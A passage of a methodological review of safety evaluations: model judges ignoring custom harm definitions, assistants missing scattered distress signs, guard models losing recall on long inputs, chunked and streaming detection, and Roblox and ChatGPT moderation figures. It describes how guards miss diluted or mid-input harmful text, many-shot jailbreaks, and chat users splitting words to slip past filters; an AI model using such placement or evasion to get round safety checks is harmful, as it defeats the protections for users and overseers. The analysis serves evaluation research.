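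More worryingly, the judges mostly failed to follow changes to the definitions. The team wrote two variants of its safety policy. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find resources on self-harm. On the multilingual prompts, following the variants required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the definition had almost no effect on accuracy under the standard policy. The judges were apparently applying a definition they had learned in training, which happened to resemble the standard one.

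Two further tests make it less likely that the judges misunderstood their instructions. In the first, the team told them that only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied this definition easily, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of the items wrong when the prompts contained real harmful content that the new definition allowed. In the second, the team kept the two policy variants but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges then made more than twice as many of the required changes.

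A model asked to label harm under a custom policy, such as one that counts a quoted slur as harmless, may apply its own policy instead. A simple check is to run the judge once with the definition and once without it. If the labels barely change, either the definition is redundant or the judge isn't using it, and neutral category names may help.

It may be easier to move a model judge toward a harmful verdict than away from one. In *CASE-Bench*, models disagreed with people mainly where the context made a request safe. In the advice study, o3 lowered its ratings by two points when a profile revealed a danger. Some judges in the ball-sports test kept flagging harmful content they should have passed. The stricter policy variant doesn't fit this pattern, since the judges also failed to start flagging neutral mentions of self-harm. Alloula and colleagues' more general explanation is that judges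 follow new information when it doesn't conflict with their training.

These experiments gave the judge a description of the situation, a user profile or an explanation of a word as context, and none included an earlier conversation. Those three kinds of context are easier to use than a remark made ten turns earlier.

### Signs of distress spread over a conversation

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) varied where warning signs appeared in an otherwise identical conversation. Over 21 turns, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with pasta and an egg. The user also mentions in passing five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the mildest depression scenario, one sign is "sorry slow, not sleeping well". They wrote each set of signs at three levels of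 severity, making nine scenarios.

The assistant received the five signs either all together at turn 21 or one at a time at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control conversation had none. The team ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so they were the same for every model.

Community mental health support workers helped design the scenarios, and two of them used a five-step scale to decide how strongly an assistant should respond in each. The steps were no acknowledgement of the distress, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then placed each reply on this scale, using only the reply and the user message it answered, at turn 21. The unit of judgment was therefore one reply, with one message as context. A reply met the standard if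 it was at least as strong as both support workers expected.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, together | At least suggested support, spread out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
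| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out, but only one of the support workers lowered an expectation, and only for the most severe depression scenario. Whether a model passes also depends heavily on how strong a response the standard requires. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs but met the standard in 3%, because the workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios.

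Peart and colleagues lightly edited the five signs so they would read naturally as one message. The drop also appeared in all six models when the researchers repeated the scattered remarks word for word, so the editing doesn't explain it.

However, scoring only the reply at turn 21 may exaggerate the gap. Suppose a model urges the user to see a doctor at turn 16, then answers only the cooking question at turn 21. The judge would record no acknowledgement of the distress. This problem can't arise when all five signs arrive at turn 21, because the model has had no earlier chance to respond. A support worker who read the whole conversation might consider the advice at turn 16 enough, or might think the fifth warning sign called for a stronger response. Also recording the strongest response at any turn would show how much earlier responses affect the gap.

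An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Peart and colleagues summarize, found a similar pattern for suicide risk. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 42% of cases when they received user messages separately, 88% when they received the same messages combined in one prompt, and 50% when they received them as a five-turn conversation. Having the whole conversation was only a little better than seeing each message alone. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, so some of its advantage may come from that instruction.

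Benchmarks in which the user states a problem clearly can therefore make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% in internal tests. Peart and colleagues object that the distress in those tests was explicit. Their own conversations are artificial in other ways, since they ran the models without a system prompt and with reasoning turned off, and the scripted user never answered questions about how they were feeling.

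The standard is also less certain than the percentages make it seem. The two support workers agreed on the expected response in 15 of 18 cases, and the team used the weaker response in the other three. In another study that the paper cites, three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the user engaged and cultural context. The judge and one of the researchers agreed closely on how strong 80 replies were (weighted kappa 0.93), but their agreement can't show that the replies were appropriate.

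### Whether to hide the earlier turns from the judge

Some researchers deliberately hide the conversation history from the judge, as Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) did in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, such as suicide or a psychotic episode. Four models then produced about 157,000 exchanges in conversations that became more alarming in stages. GPT-5-mini judged each exchange separately, excluding those in the opening stage, and marked 53% of the replies as improving the user's situation, 37% as worsening it and the rest as neutral.

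The team argues that a judge that has read turns 1 to 9 can't rate turn 10 independently. If a model has encouraged a delusion three times, a bland tenth reply may seem worse than it is. It could also seem better by comparison, as with the language models that rated toxic comments more mildly when a toxic parent comment was visible. Hiding the history also prevents a single misreading from affecting all the later labels, and the ratings show which replies went wrong instead of only that the conversation did.

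But many replies can't be judged this way. In one scenario, a user says they have set their bills to pay automatically, written down their passwords and put the deed to their house in a folder for their niece. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, praised this as practical and brave. On its own, the exchange could be about organizing paperwork. The judge marked the reply as harmful, presumably because it had context showing that the scenario was about suicide.

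The judge had this information because the team had given it a description of the scenario, including the user's background, the harmful behavior the chatbot was expected to show and the expected outcome. Its context was therefore a summary instead of the conversation itself.

The safeguarding conversations show why a judge needs a substitute of this kind. When the signs are spread out, the message at turn 21 contains only one of them, next to a request for help. A judge who saw only this message would probably accept a word of sympathy about poor sleep as an appropriate reply. Peart and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the work. People who knew about all five signs decided how strong the reply should be, and the model judge only rated the strength of the actual reply. The missing history had little effect on that rating because it depends mostly on the reply's wording.

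Human services have also gone wrong by assessing incidents one at a time. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides. In six of the reviews it covered, practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some of these cases, each police assessment had covered only the incident being reported.

Hiding earlier turns is therefore reasonable if something else supplies the facts they contain. A standard set in advance does this well, but it requires a scripted user. For real conversations, a judge could read the user's earlier messages without the system's replies. This would show the judge the user's situation but not how well the system had done so far, although some messages would be hard to follow. The psychological-risk simulation would have been a good place to try this, because its user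 messages were also written in advance. The team argues that earlier turns would bias the ratings but doesn't measure the bias, so it is hard to say whether removing it is worth losing the information.

### Labels made by judges who know the ending

Telling the judge the expected outcome introduces its own bias. In one of the simulated addiction scenarios, a young child called Mia is happy that a chatbot remembered her puppy's name and calls the chatbot her secret best friend. Three stages later, she is desperate and threatening to smash her iPad. A warm, playful answer to the early message might be harmless in most conversations that begin this way, but a judge who knows that this one ends in dependence is more likely to call it harmful.

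Hindsight could partly explain one of the study's main findings. Excluding neutral replies, the share that improved the situation rose from 52% in the first stage to 65% in the fourth. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty recognizing subtle early signs, which may be true, but a judge with hindsight would also be hardest on the early replies, where the user's messages give the least reason for concern. The harmful replies include 2,420 that the team calls "superficial engagement", meaning light-hearted conversation that ignores distress. About 91% of these come from addiction scenarios and more than half from the first stage, where hindsight would probably have the most influence.

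Human annotators sometimes also have the advantage of knowing what the user is trying to achieve. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, told their annotators this before they labeled each turn for harmful intent.

Labels like these are useful for finding out afterward where a harmful conversation began, but less suitable for training a classifier that has to decide during the conversation. Suppose a user who wants to poison someone starts by asking which garden plants are toxic. An annotator who knows the plan may label this question harmful, but parents and dog owners ask it too. This sets an error floor again, and showing the classifier more of the earlier conversation won't lower it because the missing context comes later.

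Researchers could measure the effect by having annotators label the turns in order without knowing the aim, and then again after reading the whole conversation. The first set of labels would show when a careful reader could have become suspicious. The difference between the two sets would show how many labels depend on hindsight.

### Single replies and conversations with AI tutors

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports harm rates for both single replies and conversations. It tests 11 language models as tutors in physics, chemistry and mathematics, using 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three model judges labeled the results by majority vote.

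The benchmark's definition of harm is unusually broad. Suppose a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A tutor that answers "No, x = 5" and shows every step has given a correct and polite answer, but it counts as harmful because the student no longer has to think. The benchmark divides such failures into 11 types, of which the paper's averages changed in very different ways:

| Type of harm | Single replies | Conversations |
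| --- | --- | --- |
| Relationship with the tutor (dependence, too much trust), all subjects | 17.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong or misleading information, all subjects | 60.5% | 11.9% |
| Doing the student's thinking, mathematics | 72.6% | 87.3% |
| Accepting claims without evidence, mathematics | about 68% | 26.0% |

Across all 11 types, the average harm rate rose by 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and by 11 in mathematics. Hazra and colleagues conclude that longer interaction makes tutors behave worse. They call misleading information the only exception, but their results also include the large fall in the last row.

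A tutor can have a higher failure rate per conversation than per reply without getting worse as the conversation goes on. The physics percentages are consistent with one label per conversation, because the counts they imply for the 11 types add up to 797, the number of physics conversations. If the judges failed a conversation whenever any reply in it failed, a tutor that failed in 17.7% of its replies independently would fail in 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn ones. The reported 77.8% is within that range, so this rule alone could produce the paper's most striking result.

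The any-part rule can't lower a harm rate, so something else must explain the fall in misleading information. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the additional context helps models stay accurate. Differences between the two sets of questions may also explain it. For the single questions, the team added a risky request to an ordinary problem. For the conversations, it used an escalation method from attacks on AI systems, in which a student starts with a legitimate problem and gradually pushes the tutor toward a particular failure. A language model then filtered both sets, keeping only the items it classified as risky. The students in the conversations may push harder for some types of harm than for others.

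Dependence on a tutor is also hard to see in a single reply, because a student who has asked only one question has hardly had time to become dependent. Some of the rise from 17.7% to 77.8% may reflect harm that was not visible in the smaller unit, which is a good reason to label conversations.

Two doctoral students with teaching experience checked 900 single replies and 300 conversations. The paper reports a kappa of 0.76 for this check but doesn't make clear whether it measures agreement between the two students or between them and the model judges. The kappa also combines replies and conversations, so it doesn't show whether conversations were harder to judge. Labeling every reply in the 2,820 conversations separately would show whether the tutors got worse or just had more opportunities to fail.

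## Safety classifiers on long inputs

Developers train and test most guard models on short texts, but the models must also check long documents and replies that run to thousands of words. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measures how well guard models detect harm as the input grows. Its test texts come from 17 existing safety benchmarks, in which prompts average 8 to 182 words, depending on the benchmark, and replies average fewer than 300.

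### A harmful text among Wikipedia articles

The team took short prompts and replies already labeled safe or unsafe and surrounded each one with English Wikipedia text until the input was between 256 and 32,768 words long. The short text came at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. Half of the inputs used random Wikipedia passages and half used passages on a related topic. The team had first removed every passage that any of several guard models marked unsafe. The unit of judgment is the whole input, and its correct label is that of the short text.

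The results cover 15 configurations. Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial", so each of its two versions appears once in a strict setting that counts this answer as unsafe and once in a loose setting that counts it as safe. The table shows the share of inputs judged correctly by seven of the configurations and by all 15 on average:

| Guard model | Unsafe, 250 words | Unsafe, 4,000 words | Unsafe, 32,000 words | Safe, 250 words | Safe, 32,000 words |
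| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78% | 37% | 17% | 86% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 84% | 57% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 87% | 88% |

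Recall of unsafe text fell by an average of 50 percentage points, with losses ranging from 15 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to 86 for WildGuard. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest of these models and reasons before it answers. Reasoning can't fully explain its smaller loss, because two other guard models that reason lost 44 and 63 points.

Recall of safe text changed little on average. The paper reports a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3. In 11 configurations, safe recall rose because the guards labeled more text safe, whether or not it was harmful. In the other four it fell, and these four often produced output that didn't follow the required format, which the team counted as a wrong answer. At 32,000 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs had this problem, so part of its loss came from formatting errors rather than a failure to detect harm.

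### Dilution or length

A guard could fail on long inputs because of their length, for instance if they exceed what it can process, or because of dilution, since the harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text instead of neutral filler. Average recall, excluding the loose settings, fell from 85% to 68% with the copies and from 76% to 25% with neutral filler. If the two effects add up, length explains about a third of the loss with neutral filler and dilution explains the rest.

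The control used only repeated unsafe texts, so a guard that labels any highly repetitive input "unsafe" would seem unaffected by length. Repeating safe texts as well would have shown whether this happens.

Other experiments point to dilution. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small general-purpose language models numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences and asked which ones were harmful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones the same, both precision and recall fell. The fall in precision is weak evidence of dilution, since more harmless sentences mean more chances for a false alarm even if the model treats each sentence as before. The fall in recall is better evidence, since recall depends only on how the model labels the harmful sentences, and their number didn't change.

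The models in that study still marked roughly the right number of sentences, so they could apparently estimate how much of the list was harmful, but they often picked the wrong sentences. Judging sentences one at a time produced too many flags. When Llama 3 judged Wikipedia comments this way, it caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of its flags were correct.

A much smaller amount of added text can also change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guards on inputs that included documents retrieved to help an AI system answer a question. Adding a single harmless document changed many verdicts, and adding more documents changed relatively few others. For unsafe queries, most of the changes led the guard to miss the harm.

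Detection also depends on where the harmful text appears. In the LongGuard test, guards caught more unsafe texts at either end of the input than in the middle. For prompts, this gap grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. For replies, detection was best at the beginning at every length. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that harmful sentences were easiest to detect near the beginning, but in their lists they were hardest to detect at the end. An attacker who knows how a guard behaves could put harmful text where the guard is least likely to catch it.

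### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues propose a three-step explanation for the effect of dilution, based on six of the guards. The first step involves attention, the mechanism in a language model that gives each part of the input a weight, which sets how much that part contributes to what the model computes next. These weights add up to 1 when the guard produces its verdict. As the input grew 128-fold, from 250 to 32,000 words, the weight on the harmful text shrank by a factor of three to five, while the weight on the filler grew. The guards therefore still gave the harmful text far more weight than its share of the words.

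The guard then computes a score for "unsafe" and a score for "safe". The margin is the unsafe score minus the safe score, and the verdict is "unsafe" if the margin is positive. The margin shrank as the attention weight on the harmful text shrank, and for several guards it often dropped below zero, changing the verdict to "safe". When the filler was copies of the harmful text, neither the attention nor the margin declined this way.

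Chen and colleagues checked that attention, margin and recall move together even after accounting for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. The second figure is unsurprising because the margin determines the verdict. Both figures come from only six guards at eight lengths each, and Chen and colleagues say that the correlations don't prove causation.

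Two interventions provide better evidence. In one, the team hid all the filler from the guards, leaving only the harmful text and the guard's own instructions. On inputs of 8,000 words or more, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When the guards instead saw a piece of filler as long as the harmful text, recall fell to 24%, so a shorter input alone doesn't explain the improvement. Surprisingly, the guards still answered "unsafe" about a quarter of the time with the harmful text hidden, so some of the original 48% may not reflect detection of that text.

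The other intervention changed the attention directly. A model has many attention heads, separate components that each weight the input differently, and the most active 5% supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention to the harmful text. The team selected the 5% of heads that most consistently gave the harmful text more weight than the filler, and multiplied the weight those heads gave the harmful text by eight. Recall rose by 6 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the gain was only a small part of the recall the guards had lost.

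### Chunked detection

If dilution is the problem, one remedy is to run the guard on smaller units. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece and applies the any-part rule. Chen and colleagues recommend running the guard on the whole input first and checking the pieces only if that verdict is "safe". Piece size depends on the input's length and on whether it is a prompt or a reply.

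For the six guards, this raised the average F1 from 65% to 82% over all lengths, and from 40% to 79% at 32,000 words. For comparison, a guard that flags everything would score about 73%, because 58% of the test inputs are unsafe. F1 rose by about 30 points for the two Nemotron guards but only 2 for PolyGuard, which already performed better on long inputs. The guards had to process up to three times as much text.

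Chunked detection also reached 100% recall on many-shot jailbreaks, long prompts that show an AI system many examples of harmful answers before making the real request. These are easier to detect because the examples are harmful too, so nearly any chunk can trigger an alarm. Chunking raised recall from 65% to 81% on another attack, which places one harmful instruction in a long harmless text. Neither test set includes harmless prompts, so these results don't measure false alarms.

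That cost was considerable on the main test. The share of safe inputs that the guards wrongly flagged rose from 17% to 29%. For chunked detection with a fixed piece size, it grew with the number of pieces:

| Input length | 64-word pieces | 256-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 words | 22% | 14% | 14% |
| 4,000 words | 44% | 28% | 22% |
| 32,000 words | 75% | 45% | 35% |

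A 32,000-word input has 512 pieces of 64 words. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.2% per piece of filler would be enough to produce the rise from 22% to 75%. At that setting, the average F1 was 76%, hardly better than flagging everything.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 long documents, of which 100 are harmful. At the overall rates in this test, chunked detection would catch about 30 more of the harmful documents and wrongly flag about 1,200 more of the harmless ones. Ordinary documents might cause fewer false alarms, because some of the safe texts in the test come from benchmarks of texts designed to look harmful. But they might cause more, because the team removed all the Wikipedia passages that set off a guard.

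Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) give a second example of this problem in *AprielGuard*. They tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer inputs into overlapping pieces and used the highest score. The model wrongly flagged 17% of harmless items on mostly short tests for attempts to manipulate an AI system, and 71% on records of AI agents at work, which run to 32,000 tokens. The content differs as well as the length, but we would expect the any-part rule to cause a sharp rise.

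Chen and colleagues also tried an alternative that needs less computation. It leaves the input whole and makes the selected attention heads focus more sharply. This raised F1 to 76% and false alarms to 22%. Because the method changes the guard's internal computation, it works only for guards whose weights are available, whereas chunked detection works with any guard.

Chunked detection can miss harm that is spread across an input. This weakness is more basic, and the LongGuard test can't reveal it because every harmful text in the test is one continuous passage. The stranger's messages about the red coat, the bus and the kitchen light could fall into three different chunks, each harmless on its own. Overlapping chunks would help when a boundary cuts a sentence in two, but not when the messages are thousands of words apart. The recommended version also reads the whole input once, which gives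 it one chance to detect such harm, but guards perform worst when they read long inputs whole.

### When the surrounding text matters

The LongGuard test assumes that the surrounding text never changes the correct label. This is reasonable for random Wikipedia passages, since instructions for making a bomb are still harmful when placed in an article about a river. But people's messages are usually related to each other. In the Twitter experiment by Menini and colleagues, for example, many tweets no longer seemed abusive once people saw the thread. A guard that ignored everything around the harmful text could get a perfect score in LongGuard, but it would flag a lot of friendly swearing in real threads.

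One result in the test suggests that guards do react to the surrounding text. They caught about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the unsafe texts when the Wikipedia passages were on a related topic. Chen and colleagues suggest that related passages keep the guard sensitive to the risk. If so, those passages might also make it flag more of the safe texts, which would be a reason not to count the effect as an improvement.

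The team repeated the test with other kinds of filler, including real conversations between people and chatbots. Recall fell from 69% to 27% with conversations, from 84% to 49% with computer code, and from 72% to 39% with Chinese text. The loss therefore isn't specific to Wikipedia filler, but the conversations were also unrelated to the text being judged.

Kasundra and colleagues built a more realistic test for their own guard model, AprielGuard. They took 282 long texts, such as incident reports, discussion threads and documents retrieved for an AI system, and added harmful material to about half of them while trying to keep each text coherent. For example, an incident report might contain a harmful instruction in one of its comments. Most of the texts had between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the longest had 32,000.

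On long inputs, AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught only 78%. Reasoning made almost no difference on short texts (87% with it, 89% without), so it seems to hurt detection only on longer or more complex inputs. The paper nevertheless describes the results with reasoning as strong.

The 96% result suggests that a guard can handle long inputs if its training includes them, as AprielGuard's did, with examples of up to 32,000 tokens. It doesn't show that AprielGuard is better than other guards, because the team tested no others on these texts. The team also created both the training data and the test, which may share a style. The closest comparison is on the agent records, where AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe cases, Llama Guard 3 23% and Qwen3Guard in its strict setting 25%, though AprielGuard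 had trained on this type of record too.

It is also unclear what the labels cover when the long text is a conversation. AprielGuard's instructions are to judge the safety of the last reply and check the last user message for manipulation, using earlier turns only as context. If the team added something harmful in the middle of a conversation, a guard following these instructions could correctly judge the last reply safe and still miss the harm the test was meant to measure.

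Few tests have people label entire conversations. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues had two people independently review all 182 conversations in their test set that automatic checks had marked unsafe. The team had also tried replacing individual passages in the user's messages to see whether the AI system's replies became safer. Both reviewers confirmed 84% of the conversations as unsafe where one replacement made a large difference, but only 42% where no replacement clearly helped. Either people find harm harder to recognize when it has no single source, or the automatic checks are less reliable in such cases.

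By these rates, about 36 of the 116 or so confirmed conversations had no single user passage that was clearly responsible. This roughly indicates how common spread-out harm is among deliberate attacks, but chunked detection wouldn't necessarily miss all 36, because the AI system's final reply may be plainly harmful even if every user message looks innocent. The reviewers also saw only conversations already marked unsafe, so their labels can't measure how much harm the automatic checks missed.

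Synthetic conversations may also make guards look better than they are. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 separated safe from unsafe synthetic conversations almost perfectly, but its area under the ROC curve fell to 0.70 on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the human-written set, so that set wasn't hard for every guard. The paper treats results on another set with caution because length correlated with the label, so a classifier could score well without understanding the conversations.

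### Checking a reply before it is finished

Some guards judge a text while it is still being generated. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, gives a verdict after every token of an AI system's reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team converted labels on whole replies into labels on individual tokens. Several language models continued each unsafe reply from every point in it. If at least 85% of the continuations from a point were harmful or borderline, another model judged whether the text up to that point was already unsafe, without guessing what would follow. The first point to meet both conditions marked the start of the harm, and every later token got the same label.

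The second check is needed because text that is harmless so far can have a harmful continuation. For example, "Sure, here is how to do it" contains no dangerous information, but when it follows a dangerous request, nearly every continuation might lead to harm.

The version of Qwen3Guard that judges unfinished text scores about two or three F1 points lower on English replies than the version that reads the whole reply. To test whether it stops at the right place, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each reply, because they had trouble agreeing on individual tokens. The guard first flagged the reply within the marked sentence 86% of the time. This figure probably overstates its accuracy on ordinary replies, because the team had dropped replies on which the annotators disagreed.

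Streaming guards have the same problem with false alarms as chunked detection. As *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual scoring rule, a reply counts as unsafe if the guard raises an alarm at any time. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two alarming tokens in a row, which filters out isolated errors. A guard that performs well on finished replies may still do badly under this rule, as the results from *SentGuard* on its own test set show:

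| Guard model | F1 on finished replies | Unsafe replies caught within two sentences | Safe replies flagged at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard, whole-reply version | 95% | 52% | 45% |
| WildGuard | 95% | 62% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 31% | 7% |
| SentGuard | 99% | 90% | 5% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were nearly always right about finished replies, but they wrongly flagged almost half of the safe ones at some point before the reply was complete. GPT-5.5 avoided these false flags but was slow to recognize harm. SentGuard, which checks the reply after each sentence, did best on all three measures, though it had the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test data.

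Training on unfinished replies seems to account for much of SentGuard's ability to catch unsafe replies early. On WildGuardTest, an outside test set, the full version caught 89% of unsafe replies within two sentences, while a version trained only on finished replies caught 61%. The paper argues that the full version isn't just more likely to flag any reply, because its advantage persists later in the reply. But a guard that flagged more of everything would show the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms for the version trained only on finished replies.

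Early detection may also depend less on the reply than it seems. SentGuard flagged 83% of the unsafe replies in WildGuardTest after one sentence, but it also reads the user's request. A first sentence often shows only whether the AI system is going to refuse, so SentGuard could do well by flagging replies that don't start by refusing a dangerous request. Stopping such a reply is usually right, even if its first sentence isn't harmful.

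Two other systems try to predict harm before it appears. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast harm from the unfinished text, while *AERIC* (2026) reads the internal state of the model writing the reply. AERIC therefore takes little compute to run, and it slowed replies by about 2%, compared with 79% for a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

AERIC was also tested on DiaSafety, the dataset of replies that are unsafe only in context. Its area under the ROC curve was about 0.72 at best. WildGuard scored 0.69, Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.68, and ShieldGemma 0.49, which is no better than guessing. These inputs are only two messages long, so dilution can't explain the low scores.

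## What deployed moderation systems show

Companies that run moderation systems choose the unit of judgment and seldom publish what a different unit would have produced. Outsiders see only the results, such as masked words in a chat, rates in a company blog post or a ruling on an appeal. They can therefore learn much more about what kinds of errors these systems make than about how often they make them.

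### Roblox chat in blocks of 50 lines

Roblox is a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its filter checks each chat message before it appears on screen and replaces whatever it blocks with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games and converted the video to text, which gave them about two million messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked something in 4% of the messages.

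The team then cut the stream into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, which the paper calls conversations. The blocks had to be long enough to show people replying to each other and intentions building up, but short enough for a language model and human reviewers to handle. The paper also mentions that language models tend to miss material in the middle of long inputs. It doesn't report tests of other block sizes.

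Two annotators labeled a random sample of 2,000 blocks and settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. They labeled 287 of the 1,967 English blocks (14.6%) unsafe. The team tried four language models on these blocks and chose gpt-oss-120b, which flagged 71% of the unsafe ones. Only 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe.

The model labeled 5,208 of the remaining blocks "Absolutely UNSAFE", its most confident category. (The paper's other total, 7,254, counts some blocks more than once.) The team read samples of these for each type of harm until they found no new patterns, and confirmed 322 of the 440 sampled blocks. They confirmed 68% of those sampled for grooming (attempts to win a child's trust to exploit them) and 49% of those sampled for sexual content.

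The model's instructions may explain some of the false alarms. They list mild swearing such as "damn" under "Absolutely UNSAFE", so one word could cause a whole block to be labeled unsafe. Kaushik and Hasan conclude that grooming dominates the harm they found, but the model labeled slightly more blocks as profanity or bullying.

Some messages that got past the filter were harmful only in combination. One user asked another, apparently a sixth grader, for a phone number. After the filter masked a message, the user sent "numbe" and then "r". Another user got the name of the chat app Discord past the filter by describing how it starts and ends.

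In a longer exchange, one player wanted to see another. The second player mentioned a house number and two cars, and the first suggested meeting that day. Kaushik and Hasan present this as grooming, and it may well be. But at least two of the four games are role-playing games, so the house and cars could have been in the game. The researchers kept only the chat window from their recordings, so the transcript doesn't show whether they were.

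Other messages, such as misspelled swear words or "i wish i can die", needed no context, so a better filter for single messages could have caught them. The paper doesn't count the two kinds separately, so it doesn't show how much a larger unit would help. The recordings also can't show whether Roblox later banned anyone or checked the same chats with another system. Lawsuits in the United States allege that the company fails to stop users from grooming children and trying to lure them to other apps. The study's examples are consistent with those allegations but don't prove them.

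A different block size would change the results for the same chat. With 100-line blocks, the unsafe share would be between 15% and 29% under the any-part rule, depending on how often unsafe blocks are next to each other.

Block size also limits which harms a reader can see. At the average rate in the recordings, 50 lines go by in about half a minute. The servers hold 15 to 48 players, so a block may contain only a few lines from any one exchange. Kaushik and Hasan point out that grooming evolves slowly, so a half-minute block would show little of it. Longer blocks would show more, but they would also contain more unrelated chat, which made guard models miss harm in the long-input tests. Following the same pair of players over time would probably work better than adding lines. Overlapping the blocks would also keep the parts of a split word, such as "numbe" and "r", together.

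### OpenAI's rates per user and per message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports harm rates for the same system by user and by message. The user rate is the share of weekly active users who show a sign of a given concern, and the message rate is the share of all messages that contain one.

| Concern | Weekly users | Messages | User rate divided by message rate |
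| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The same concern can therefore look several times as common when OpenAI counts people instead of messages. The user rate works like the any-part rule applied to a week of one person's messages. The first ratio is imprecise because the message rate of 0.01% has only one significant digit, so rounding alone would allow a ratio anywhere from about 4 to 15.

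The suicide figures are not directly comparable. For users, OpenAI counted explicit signs of planning or intent, but for messages it also counted implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Applying the broader definition to users would raise the user rate, so the ratio of 3 is probably too low.

These ratios also give some indication of how concerning messages cluster by user. Each ratio equals the average user's weekly messages divided by the number of concerning messages an affected user sends in a week. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, an affected user would send about ten that suggest psychosis or mania. OpenAI doesn't report that average, nor does it report a rate per conversation, which would be the most useful figure for comparing units. It also doesn't say whether the system that labeled a message had read the earlier ones.

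OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the rates considerably, because the concerns are rare. At a rate of one message in 10,000, a detector that caught every real case and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would produce about ten false alarms for each real case. Counting users instead of messages raises the base rate, but a week of messages also gives the detector more chances to flag a user wrongly.

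Mental health experts also reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. OpenAI's post doesn't include a correction for chance agreement. Kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if the experts found half the responses undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they found a fifth undesirable. Either way, people with clinical training still disagreed a good deal.

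### Warning signs across a conversation

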